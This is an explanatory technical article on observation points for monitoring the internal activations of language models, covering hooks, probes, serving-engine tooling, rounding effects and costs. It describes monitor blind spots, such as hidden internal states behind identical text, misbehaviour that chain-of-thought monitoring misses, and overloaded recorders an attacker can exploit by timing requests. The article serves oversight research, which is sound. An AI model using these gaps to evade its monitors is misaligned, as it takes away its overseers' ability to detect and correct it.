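# Observation points for monitoring the internal states of AI systems

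## What an observation point is

An observation point is a fixed place in an AI model, or in the software that runs the model as an agent, where a monitoring system copies out a value while the model works. These models are mostly large language models, neural networks that read text and continue it. To produce its output, such a network computes many intermediate numbers, grouped into vectors called activations. The software normally discards activations once the next step no longer needs them, but a monitoring system can use observation points to keep some of them.

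The purpose of an observation point is oversight. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three can be done from text alone, and internal readings are useful to the extent that the text leaves something out.

An observation point is defined by a place, a moment, the value copied out, and the reader that receives it. A typical one might copy the output of the model's sixth layer (place) each time the model produces a word of its answer (moment), as a vector of 768 numbers (value), and send it to a program on the same machine (reader). Changing any of these changes the evidence. For example, the layer's output at the end of the user's question bears on what the user wants, while its output during the answer bears on what the model is doing about it. The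 definition includes the reader, even though the copying code can be identical for every reader, because much of the design depends on whether the point serves a program that can still hold back the answer or an investigator who opens a file a month later.

### Copying, interpreting and acting

A copied vector has no label. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, turns the vector into a score, such as the estimated chance that a user is asking for help with a weapon. A monitor is the whole system of observation points, probes or human reviewers, thresholds, and responses to a high score. Distinguishing these parts helps diagnose failures. If a monitor misses a dangerous request, perhaps no observation point covered the layer that carried the information, or perhaps the probe scored the request correctly but the threshold was too high, which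 retraining the probe would not fix.

An output log records what a system sends out, such as answers, commands, and calls to other programs. An observation point may supply data to such a log, particularly when the point is in the agent software, but logging outputs does not require access to the inside of the model.

The same observation point can be used to read a value or to change it, through the same mechanism. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the manual page of a software library for studying language models, describes a hook point as a named module that passes its input through unchanged. A programmer attaches a function to it. If the function returns a vector of the same shape, that vector replaces the activation, and if it returns nothing, the model continues as before. To be sure that a monitoring system only observes, someone has to check the attached code.

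### One token through a small transformer

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but has the essential parts. Suppose it receives the text "Hello, world". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Here there are three: "Hello", the comma, and "world" with its leading space. The third token then passes through these stages:

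1. **Embedding.** The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the token and adds another vector for its position. The sum begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later part reads from and adds to. A monitor could read it already, but would learn only which token stands where.
2. **Attention.** GPT-2 has twelve layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention carries information between tokens. It computes a query vector for "world", and a key vector and a value vector for every token so far. The better the query matches a token's key, the more weight that token's value gets, and attention adds the weighted mixture to the residual stream of "world". Queries, keys, values and weights are all open to copying.
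3. **MLP.** The multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, presses the negative ones towards zero, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it to the residual stream. A monitor can copy the 3,072 numbers, or the residual stream after the addition.
4. **The remaining layers.** The other eleven layers do the same with different weights, so that one token yields twelve successive versions of its residual stream.
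5. **Output scores.** The model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, one for each token it could produce next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. This is the last reading place before a single choice replaces all those numbers.

Leaving out some rescaling, and writing *h* for a token's residual stream, each layer amounts to two additions:

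*h* ← *h* + Attention(*h*, earlier tokens)

*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Because every part adds to the same vector, the residual stream after a given layer holds the accumulated work of everything before it.

The model processes all three tokens of "Hello, world" in parallel, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decode, it appends the token it has chosen, runs the layers for that token alone, chooses another, and repeats. Readings from prefill cover the whole prompt and are available before the first word of the answer exists. During decode, readings arrive one token at a time, and the user may already see part of the answer.

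Each of these places can have an exact name. In TransformerLens, which numbers layers from zero, the residual stream after the sixth layer is called `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. The name specifies where the model computed the vector but not what the vector represents.

### Tracepoints and system calls

Operating systems have long had observation points, and their designers faced the same choices. The Linux kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware, contains static tracepoints, which developers write into its source code. Desnoyers explains in *Using the Linux Kernel Tracepoints* that each has a name and a declared list of parameters. When a tracepoint is off, it adds a check of one condition and uses a few bytes of memory. When it is on, the kernel calls the attached function each time execution reaches the tracepoint, then continues. The compiler checks that the function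 accepts the declared parameters, so whoever attaches it knows what types of values it will receive.

A kprobe needs no such preparation. An engineer can set one on almost any instruction in a running kernel. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, explains that the system saves a copy of the instruction and writes a breakpoint over the original. When the processor hits the breakpoint, it saves its registers, runs the engineer's handler, executes the saved instruction and continues. On 2005 processors, each hit took 0.5 to 1.0 microseconds. The handler can also change the registers, so engineers can use kprobes to inject faults as well as to observe the kernel.

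This freedom has a price in interpretation. The handler receives raw registers, and somebody has to work out which variable each one held. According to *Linux Static Tracepoints*, reading local variables inside a function takes an additional tool and a kernel compiled with debugging information, whereas a developer can simply hand any important variable to a static tracepoint. There is a quieter failure as well. The compiler sometimes pastes a function's code into the places that use it, and a kprobe on the original does not follow the pasted copies. The engineer sees fewer hits than expected and may not know why. (Kernel programmers use "probe" for the attached function or the breakpoint. In AI research the word means the trained classifier.)

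A hook point in a language model has a stable name, like a tracepoint, but it exposes only raw numbers, like a register. Unlike with a register, there is no source code that shows which variable the numbers stand for.

The clearest contrast with a model's internal values is the system call, through which an ordinary program requests a service from the kernel. The call `read` takes a number identifying an open file, a memory address for the data, and a maximum number of bytes. It returns the number of bytes read, zero at the end of the file, or minus one for an error. Someone who records these values knows in advance what they mean, because many programs depend on the kernel keeping to that description. Training produced the 412th number in GPT-2's sixth layer without any such description.

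### Test points and observability

A test point on a circuit board is a metal pad where a technician can touch an instrument's lead, and the circuit diagram often gives the voltage to expect there. Such pads are useful because the signals at a board's connectors may not be enough to determine what is happening inside it. The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined this problem precisely in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems.

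Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify now in order to predict its later behaviour. Its outputs are the variables that one can measure directly, such as a car's speed. Observability then concerns whether the outputs, followed over time, suffice to recover the state. For linear systems, Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, wrote

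d*x*/d*t* = *Fx* + *Gu*,  *y* = *Hx*,

where *x* is the state, *u* the input and *y* the output, and *F*, *G* and *H* are matrices. The system is completely observable if no change of coordinates splits the state variables into two groups such that the second affects neither the first group nor the output.

His example of a system that fails the test is a small circuit with a coil and a capacitor. Let *x*₁ be the magnetic flux in the coil, *x*₂ the charge on the capacitor, *u* the applied voltage and *y* the current into the circuit. With resistances of one unit, and the capacitance *C* numerically equal to the inductance *L*, the equations are

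d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁/*L* + *u*,  d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂/*L* + *u*,  *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*L* + *u*.

The applied voltage changes the sum of the flux and the charge, but only their difference affects the current, so the sum can't be detected at the terminals. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and *y* = *u*. From outside, the circuit then looks like a plain resistor, and no sequence of applied voltages will reveal the stored energy. Adding one internal measurement, a voltmeter across the capacitor, is enough to recover the full state. The voltmeter gives *x*₂, the current gives the difference, and *x*₁ follows from the two. Kalman also proved that, in general, records of inputs and outputs identify only the part of a linear system that is both observable and reachable from its inputs.

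The same question applies to language models, although they are not linear. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's visible text determines its internal trajectory. They proved that it does for an ordinary transformer whose whole context is visible. Such a model carries only its window of recent tokens from one step to the next, each new token enters that window, and the window's contents determine the activations. Anyone with the weights and the complete text can therefore recompute the activations later.

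The result fails once part of the text is hidden, for example when a provider puts a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's words. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, 100 different hidden prompts of one token each, and compared continuations of up to 100 tokens. The largest group of internal trajectories that led to identical text made up about 35% of the total in GPT-2 and 20% in Llama-2-7B. When they optimised a user prompt to tell the hidden prompts apart, the largest group in GPT-2 shrank to 1% of the possibilities, but still contained more than one. These were small models that always chose the highest-scoring token, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems, but the experiment still shows that different internal trajectories can produce the same text.

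A developer with the weights and the full context could get the same reading by running the model again, so an observation point only saves that second run and provides the reading in time to act on it. Kalman's notion of observability covers only whether the numbers can be recovered. That is enough for his circuit, because everyone knows what charge is, but a developer who has every activation may still not know whether the model is lying.

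### Three hard cases

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. The serving software handles every token of it, so a monitoring program can copy the tokens as they appear, which makes that place in the software an observation point. The value copied is the text itself, which holds much less information than the model's internal vectors. As Liu and colleagues note, infinitely many different vectors would have led to the same chosen word. Even so, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring this text was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, acknowledges that some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed.

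The key-value cache is harder to classify. During decode, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. For the small GPT-2, that makes 18,432 numbers per token (twelve layers, each with a key and a value of 768). The cache stores internal states, but only the model's own attention uses them. By the definition above, it becomes an observation point when a monitoring program starts to read it. The program can choose when to read more freely than usual, because the entries persist until the software frees the memory. The cache holds only what later tokens can look up, so it doesn't include the queries or the 3,072 numbers inside each MLP.

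A model's report on itself is not an observation point. The question adds tokens to the context, the model computes new activations in response, and the answer is a new output, shaped by training like any other. Nothing copies out the state that the question was about. In Kalman's terms, the questioner has applied another input and measured another output. The answer can still be informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply made the models easier to monitor. But a self-report cannot replace a reading of the earlier activations, because that reading is needed to check whether the report matches them.

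Whoever sets up an observation point has to decide where in the model or its software to put it, how much time and memory the copying may take, and whose access it relies on. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet can attach a hook to it only if the provider allows it. Whoever uses the reading also needs to know what it means. The manual explains this for a system call, but someone has to run experiments to find out what an activation means.

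## Where a model can be read, and how a hook is attached

A transformer can be read at about a dozen places in every layer, plus a few before the first layer and after the last. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which do the same computation in parallel with different weights. The smallest GPT-2, the earlier example, has twelve heads per layer. For each token, every head uses a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each, so the twelve heads together have 768 query numbers, 768 key numbers and 768 value numbers.

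| Place | Numbers per token in the smallest GPT-2 | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | 1 | The token's number in the vocabulary |
| Residual stream | 768 at each reading | The sum of everything added so far |
| Queries | 768 per layer | What each head compares with the keys |
| Keys | 768 per layer | What each head compares with the queries |
| Values | 768 per layer | What this token can pass on to later ones |
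| Attention pattern | 12 per layer for each token so far | The weights each head gives to those tokens |
| Attention output | 768 per layer | What attention adds to the residual stream |
| MLP activations | 3,072 per layer | The expanded vector inside the MLP |
| MLP output | 768 per layer | What the MLP adds to the residual stream |
| Key-value cache | 18,432 over all layers | Keys and values kept for later tokens |
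| Final scores | 50,257 | One score for each possible next token |

Token identities show exactly what text the model received, including a system prompt that the user never sees, but not how the model processed it. A monitor still needs them to match each vector to its token.

In each layer, a monitor can copy the residual stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. Subtracting the first copy from the second gives what attention added, and subtracting the second from the third gives what the MLP added. A single copy doesn't separate these contributions.

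A query alone shows little because its effect depends on the keys it is compared with. The attention pattern combines the two. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, captured every pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it processed an unfinished sentence that opens with "While John and Mary" and later has John giving someone a notebook. In one head of layer 2, the repeated "John" put its attention weight on the first "John". In a head of layer 19, every token put its weight on "While", regardless of position. The layer 2 head seems to be looking up a name, but the layer 19 pattern is not good evidence that "While" is the most important word. A pattern shows which tokens a head read from, but it doesn't show what information the head copied, which is in the values, or whether later layers used that information.

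Attention patterns also take up a lot of space, because their size grows with the square of the text's length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2's patterns contain about 72 million numbers, compared with 9 million for the residual stream recorded after every layer.

Changing a few numbers inside an MLP can have a specific effect on a model's output. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three of these numbers to a high value in one layer of Llama-3-8B, and the model continued "The truth is the" with "lie". The experiment shows that the change influenced that sentence, but it doesn't establish what the three numbers represent elsewhere.

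The key-value cache contains only kinds of values already listed. The final scores, once converted to probabilities, show how likely the alternatives were, which the chosen token alone does not show. They cover only the next token and don't show how the model arrived at them.

### From forward hooks to compiled operators

Most open models are PyTorch programs. PyTorch is a Python library for neural networks, and it builds a model from nested modules. A module is an object with a function named `forward` that turns inputs into outputs. A layer is a module, and so are the attention part and the MLP inside it. To read a layer, a programmer calls `register_forward_hook` on its module and supplies a function. From then on, each pass through the layer goes like this:

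1. PyTorch runs the module's `forward` and obtains its output.
2. PyTorch calls the programmer's function with the module, its inputs and its output.
3. The function copies what it needs and, like a function at a TransformerLens hook point, can replace the output.

PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* is a variant that attaches one function to every module at once. Its manual page gives the same sequence and describes the variant as only for debugging and profiling.

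A forward hook receives only a module's inputs and outputs. In the usual GPT-2 code, the residual stream between attention and the MLP is a local variable of the layer, and no module returns it. But it is the input to the next normalisation module, so a pre-hook, which runs before that module's `forward`, can read it. In the Llama code of Hugging Face's Transformers library, one plain function rotates the queries and keys to mark each token's position, and another uses them immediately. Neither function is a module, so a forward hook can't reach the rotated queries.

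TransformerLens solves this by adding module boundaries. Its hook points are themselves modules, so a developer can place one after any line of the model's code and attach an ordinary forward hook to it. Somebody has to write these hook points into the code first, so the older version of the library contains its own implementation of each architecture. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that these implementations may differ subtly from the originals.

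The library runs functions at the same hook point in the order in which the programmer attached them, so a monitoring function attached after an editing function receives the edited vector. A function attached outside a temporary block stays until someone removes it, so an editing function left over from an earlier experiment can keep altering the model.

NNsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, leaves the model's code alone and has the researcher write a plan. In the 2024 version it works as follows:

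1. NNsight wraps every module in an object that offers an `.input` and an `.output`.
2. The researcher opens a block of code with `model.trace(...)` and writes ordinary PyTorch inside it, for instance to take a layer's output and average it over the tokens. No numbers exist yet. The `.output` is a placeholder, and each operation on it becomes a node in an "intervention graph".
3. When the block ends, NNsight removes the nodes that contribute to nothing and runs the rest alongside the model, each at the point where its data become available.
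4. NNsight discards every value that the researcher has not marked with `save`.

It can also catch errors before a real run by sending dummy tensors through the model. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a dummy tensor has a shape but no contents. Later versions can also reach some local variables inside a module, but this depends on the exact source code, and Dumas warns that it may break when Hugging Face renames a variable.

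Forward hooks don't fit well with the way companies serve models. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, records a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays it without calling any Python functions, including hooks. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that forward hooks run only in eager mode, in which Python issues every operation separately. By default, the plug-in it describes builds the copying into the graph instead.

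DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' system, does the same with a general-purpose hook. In the model's code, the hook looks much like a TransformerLens hook point, and adding one takes two lines. But its `forward` calls a custom GPU operation, which becomes part of the recorded graph. On each replay, the GPU copies the activation into a reserved buffer in its own memory and continues computing with the original. A separate thread on the host computer later collects the copy and matches it with its request and tokens. If the operator disables a hook before the run, the copying operation is left out of the graph. Hook locations are therefore less flexible than in NNsight, where a researcher can write a new plan for every prompt, although DMI-Lib can still skip individual requests while the model is running. The DMI project page describes the system as a research preview for the GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and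 Qwen3 families.

Serving engines also process several users' requests in one pass, so a hook may receive a single tensor containing all their tokens. *vLLM-Lens*, a vLLM plug-in in the UK AI Security Institute's code repository, separates the tokens by request using vLLM's own records of where each request's tokens begin and its list of request identifiers. A mistake in this step would attribute one user's activations to another. The problem doesn't arise when a researcher runs one prompt at a time, which is a good reason to test a monitor on simultaneous requests from different users before relying on it.

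### Values that the software never stores

A hook can copy only what is stored in memory, and the attention pattern often is not. A textbook implementation computes and stores a full table of attention weights, then uses it to mix the values. Fused implementations, such as FlashAttention, combine these steps in a single GPU program. The program works through the weights piece by piece in the processor's registers and small fast memory and stores only the resulting mixture, so there is never a full table to copy. Yu and colleagues list attention scores and patterns as inaccessible for this reason. Reading them would require changing the fused program itself.

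One workaround is to switch to the eager implementation, which stores the table. nnterp, the library that Dumas describes, returns attention patterns only with this implementation. Eager attention is slower, and in low precision it gives slightly different results.

The other way is to copy the queries and keys and recompute the pattern later. Ko and colleagues do this in Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in text the model reads. It measures how much attention selected heads pay to the original instruction and treats a low value as a warning. Their example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model lists 41 heads and keeps only the query of the last token. This is far less data than a full set of patterns, but someone first had to run experiments on this particular model to find the 41 heads.

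Ready-made interfaces narrow the choice further. Hugging Face's generation function can return hidden states (its name for the residual stream at layer boundaries), attention patterns and final scores, but not the values inside an MLP. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares vLLM's extraction feature with DMI-Lib, ProjectDMX's own tool. On Qwen3-4B, vLLM's feature saves 37 hidden-state tensors per request, and the documented version covers only prompt tokens. DMI-Lib makes roughly 438 copies per pass, during both prefill and decode. ProjectDMX chose a comparison that favors its own tool, but the restriction to prompt tokens is serious for safety monitoring, because a monitor with only those readings could assess a request but would have no data on the answer.

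### How a hook can change the output

Reading a value can change the model's output through rounding, even when the hook passes the value on unchanged. Serving software usually stores activations in bf16, a 16-bit format accurate to two or three decimal digits, and does some of the arithmetic in fp32, a 32-bit format accurate to about seven. To save time, a compiler fuses successive operations into one GPU program that keeps intermediate results in fp32 and rounds to bf16 at the end. A hook between two of these operations needs the intermediate result in memory, in bf16, so the GPU has to round earlier.

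Suppose the intermediate result is 1.003 and the next operation multiplies it by 3. Without the hook, the GPU computes 3.009 and rounds it to 3.015625, the nearest bf16 number. With the hook, the GPU first rounds 1.003 to 1, so the result is 3.

Yu and colleagues checked this hook by hook, using Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. In bf16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the model's output. The output stayed identical to the last bit with hooks on:

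- the token identities
- the values, each head's weighted mixture, and the attention output
- the MLP's input, activations and output
- the final normalisation and the final scores

In fp32, where storing a value adds no rounding, every hook that could read anything left the output identical.

They attribute the exception for queries and keys to disrupted fusion. Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys and then rotates them, and an optimiser can combine these two steps, so this is plausibly the fusion that was disrupted. *Sol-H3* (2026), which is about speeding up a different transformer, MiniMax-H3, lists this pair among the operations it fuses and cautions that fused arithmetic may not match the original bit for bit. Compilers can even remove a rounding step that the programmer wrote. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a compiler that kept a product in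 fp32 despite an explicit conversion to bf16 and back, so the fused program rounded once where PyTorch rounds twice.

Such differences matter more when the model's leading tokens have similar scores. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions with fused and with eager attention. In fp32, every score agreed to within 0.0001 between the two versions. In bf16, the largest difference in any token's score averaged 2.08, and the top-scoring token changed on 8.0% of the prompts. Across their experiments, such changes were concentrated on prompts where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Because each token becomes part of the context for the next, one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

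Swapping the whole attention implementation is a much bigger disturbance than adding a hook, so 8.0% is probably far too high an estimate for hooks. Ordinary serving isn't perfectly stable either, since running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top token on 1.0% of prompts. Still, a team that switches to eager mode to get attention patterns is studying a program that sometimes answers differently from the one its users have. Even a small difference could matter when the choice between refusing and complying is borderline.

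Running the safety tests with the production hooks in place is a sensible precaution. Wu and Xu also recommend recording the engine version, attention implementation, number format and hardware, and replaying the same inputs under the same batching to see whether the scores agree. Without that information, an investigator can't tell whether an odd reading came from the model or from the software around it.

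### Names across model families

The same place has different names in different models. In Hugging Face's code, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` for GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` for Llama. Names can also change within one library. `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in the older TransformerLens system is `blocks.5.hook_out` in the newer one, which accepts both names if the user turns on a compatibility mode.

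nnterp puts a uniform set of names on top of NNsight. It keeps a table of renaming rules for each architecture, so that `layers_output[5]` returns the output of the sixth layer in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and many others, while the original Hugging Face code still does the computing. When nnterp loads a model, it also runs some tests. It checks that the modules' outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to one (if the user has enabled them), that changing an activation changes the model's output, and that skipping layers works as it should.

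These tests proved useful when version 4.54 of the Transformers library changed what a Llama or Qwen layer returns. Earlier versions returned a tuple, a short list whose first entry was the tensor of activations, while the new version returned the tensor itself. Much existing code used `output[0]` to take the first entry of the tuple, but the same expression selects the first prompt when it is applied to a tensor that holds several. Python raises no error, so a script meant to collect activations from eight prompts could collect them from only one. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

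For a monitor in production, a bug of this kind would be worse than a crash, because the probe would still receive numbers of roughly the right size and produce scores. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and says they may miss subtle errors. Comparing a few stored activations with fresh ones after every software update would be an easy additional check.

### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

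In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to a few. A monitor can also read the router's scores. The MLP activations are harder to use than in an ordinary model, because each expert produces activations only for the tokens it receives, and two neighbouring tokens may share no experts. The residual stream avoids this problem because it combines the experts' outputs. nnterp can load several such models, including Mixtral and a version of Qwen3, but in 2025 Dumas still listed access to the router's scores as future work.

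The rounding results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models either, since Yu and colleagues tested a dense model, which has no experts. When a router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference could send a token to the other expert, and the resulting change would not be small.

Many mixture-of-experts models are too large for one GPU, and the way the engine divides them determines what each GPU can copy. When several GPUs share the arithmetic of a layer, they add up their partial results after each part of the layer, so they all hold the same residual stream. *vLLM-Lens* therefore copies it from one GPU, and its developers have run lie-detection probes this way on models as large as Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. *vLLM-Lens* reads only the residual stream. Queries and MLP activations remain split across GPUs. DMI-Lib copies each piece where it is computed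 and labels it with its GPU's position in the division, and the user has to join the pieces later.

State-space models, such as Mamba, and other recurrent designs replace attention in some or all layers with a fixed-size state that each new token updates. These layers have no attention pattern and no cache with an entry for every token. A monitor can read the state instead, but this is less convenient than reading a cache because each update overwrites the previous state, so the monitor has to copy it at the right moment. The layers still add their results to a residual stream, so hooks there work much as before. NNsight can also be used with these models, since it works with any PyTorch module, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a study that used NNsight to investigate how Mamba recalls facts.

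Following a layer's state closely can require rewriting the layer. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) examines a 27-billion-parameter model in which some layers use a recurrence named Gated DeltaNet. When the model is served, a fused program computes this recurrence in chunks of many tokens, so the researchers wrote a plain PyTorch version in fp32 to observe it. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, the outputs of the served bf16 program differed from those of the rewritten version by a median of 0.38%. This was larger than the smallest disturbance they wanted to measure, 0.1%, so they compared disturbed and undisturbed runs only within the rewritten version. When they left out one scaling factor for the queries, the rewritten version's outputs were off by 91.2% but its final states still agreed, so comparing only the states would have missed the error.

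## What it costs to read internal states

An observation point can slow a model down in several ways. The GPU has to compute the reading, such as a probe's score. If the reading is needed outside the GPU, the machine has to move it over a connection much slower than the GPU's own memory. The hook may also prevent the serving software from using some of its speed optimisations, which can slow the model down more than the reading itself.

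Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, roughly the shape of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. At two bytes a number, one token's residual stream after one layer takes up 16,384 bytes. For all layers, that makes

80 × 16,384 bytes ≈ 1.31 MB per token.

At one reading per layer, a server that handles 10,000 tokens a second across all its users' prompts and answers would produce 13.1 GB of readings a second, or about 1.1 petabytes a day. The tokens themselves, at four bytes each, come to 40 KB a second. A GPU usually talks to its host computer over a PCIe connection, which carries at most about 32 or 64 GB a second in each direction, depending on its generation. That is enough for one reading per layer but not for seven of the same size, which would come to 92 GB a second.

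Now suppose that a linear probe runs on the GPU where the model computes the activation. The probe multiplies each of the activation's 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, which is all that has to leave the GPU. This takes 8,192 multiply-adds. The model itself does about 70 billion per token, because it uses nearly every parameter once. The probe therefore adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation, and a probe at every layer would add less than one part in 100,000.

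Once the activations are gone, an operator who kept the text, which takes little storage, can recompute them to train a different probe.

### Computing the reading on the GPU

A probe adds very few multiply-adds, but the GPU also has to start an extra program and fetch the probe's weights. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured the resulting slowdown in a system that compiles probes and similar programs into vLLM's CUDA graph. Running nine such programs one at a time under full load, on models of up to 123 billion parameters, reduced throughput by 1.84% on average. Most of the nine change activations as well as read them. A probe reading a single layer was among the programs that reduced throughput least. With six programs active at once, throughput was 9.7% below that of plain vLLM.

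A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts an activation into a much longer vector of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a concept that people recognise. Spanioli and David (2026) estimate in *GateWatch* that a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features takes about 59 million multiply-adds per token for Gemma-2-9B. Running one at each of the model's 42 layers would add about 2.5 billion multiply-adds per token, more than a quarter of what the model itself uses.

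A monitor's memory use can slow a system more than its computation does. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, five autoencoder programs for Llama-3.1-70B occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, space the key-value cache could have used to serve more people at once. Switching off the programs' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the cache raised it by another 20%.

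GateWatch avoids this by computing only the features that a monitor needs, 3.8 on average, and combining them with a few logic gates. Such a rule might flag a text if one feature was active anywhere in it and another was not active at the last token. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of these monitors on one A100 GPU, reading across all layers and tokens, and kept 97–98% of the normal throughput. Small neural-network probes and full autoencoder probes that read the same layers and tokens kept 66–81%. But 1,000 plain logistic-regression probes kept 95–96%, so speed alone is a weak reason to choose logic gates. Their advantage is that a person can read the rule, but they are less accurate, averaging 80.5% over 24 classification tasks against 83.8% for the best probe on raw activations. Many of the monitors in the speed test were synthetic, and many of the rival probes had random weights. This doesn't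 affect the timing, but it means that nobody has shown a thousand useful monitors running together.

Reading attention patterns takes extra computation for another reason, which is that fused attention programs never store them. Blum and colleagues modified the fused program. Their version, FlashInspect, still processes the earlier tokens block by block, but it records every token whose provisional weight exceeds a chosen threshold. A provisional weight can only shrink as more tokens are included in the total, so the program misses no weight that ends up above the threshold, and a second step discards those that have fallen below it. The list of recorded tokens stays short because a head's weights add up to one, so at most ten tokens can have a weight of 0.1 or more. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect reduced the throughput of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing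 the weights separately.

### How DMI-Lib moves activations off the GPU

Sometimes the activations themselves have to leave the GPU, for example to build a training set for new probes. The simplest code copies each one to the host and makes the GPU wait until it has arrived. DMI-Lib avoids the wait as follows:

1. Before each pass, the host prepares a list of the readings to expect, with the request, the tokens and the shape of each. It can do this because the serving software already knows which requests are in the batch and which hooks are on.
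2. When the pass reaches a hook, the GPU copies the activation into a ring buffer in its own memory and goes on with the original. A ring buffer is a fixed stretch of memory that the GPU fills from start to end and then fills again from the start, as long as the host has collected what was there.
3. The GPU writes a 64-byte note for the host, giving the position and length of the copy and marking it as ready.
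4. A separate thread on the host keeps checking for these notes. Once enough copies are ready, it transfers them together while the GPU carries on with the model.
5. Other threads match the copies with the list from step 1, cut them up by request and send them to a database.

Yu and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. They ran three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) with Hugging Face's software, using 500 requests from two collections of chatbot conversations. Every tool had to deliver the activations to the host's memory. With seven hooks in each layer, or 224 to 280 in total, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time, ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34.0–59.8%, and NNsight added 54.1–71.2%.

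A smaller experiment in the same work shows what takes up the time. It ran Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens each, and included a version of DMI-Lib that has no ring buffer and instead calls Python at each hook.

| Method | Extra time in prefill | Extra time in decode | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% | Copying in prefill, transfer in decode |
| DMI-Lib without its ring buffer | 21.63% | 63.67% | Disturbed serving path |
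| Hugging Face's built-in extraction | 106.2% | 11.3% | Waiting for transfers |
| PyTorch forward hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% | Both of the above |

Hugging Face's extraction barely disturbs the model's computation but makes it wait for each transfer. The wait is a severe problem in prefill, where one pass in this test produces vectors for 8,192 tokens, but tolerable in decode, where a pass produces them for 64. By contrast, DMI-Lib without the ring buffer spends about 95% or more of its extra time on the computation itself, because the Python calls prevent the GPU from replaying its recorded operations. A faster connection would do little to reduce that delay.

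Setting aside 2 GB for the buffer also reduced the largest batch of Qwen3-14B that fit on the H100 from 124 sequences to 116. In a separate test, writing everything to a database on disk added a further 4.9% to the running time.

These percentages also depend on the engine. Hugging Face's software is slower than vLLM, so it produces fewer activations per second for the connection to carry. Yu and colleagues also ran DMI-Lib on vLLM, copying the residual stream at every layer, and it added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests a second. This figure is more relevant to a live service than the 0.4%, though it covers far fewer hooks.

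### When the connection is full

A buffer helps only briefly if the model produces activations faster than the connection can carry them. If the server in the earlier example produced 13.1 GB a second and the host could collect only 10 GB, a 2 GB buffer would fill in about 0.65 seconds. After that, either the model has to wait or some of the readings have to be discarded.

DMI-Lib lets the operator switch off whole groups of hooks before a run. If the host still falls behind, the default policy pauses the model until the host catches up, which keeps the record complete. The alternative policy, "best effort", stops recording some requests. It can stop recording the newest requests first, so that those close to finishing get a complete record, or protect requests that match a pattern the operator has chosen.

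Yu and colleagues caused an overload by running only prefill, the phase that produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 12.9–31.6% to the running time. All 325 hooks, including those on attention patterns, added 575–726%, making the run about seven to eight times as long. Enlarging the buffer only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks added 807%. Recording fewer requests cut the extra time from 692% to 56%.

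Even 56% is a lot for a commercial service. For safety monitoring, it also matters which requests go unrecorded. Under the newest-first rule, an attacker could send a request when the system is busy to make it less likely to be recorded. It seems safer to drop hooks than requests, or to run a lightweight probe on every request and export activations only for suspicious ones.

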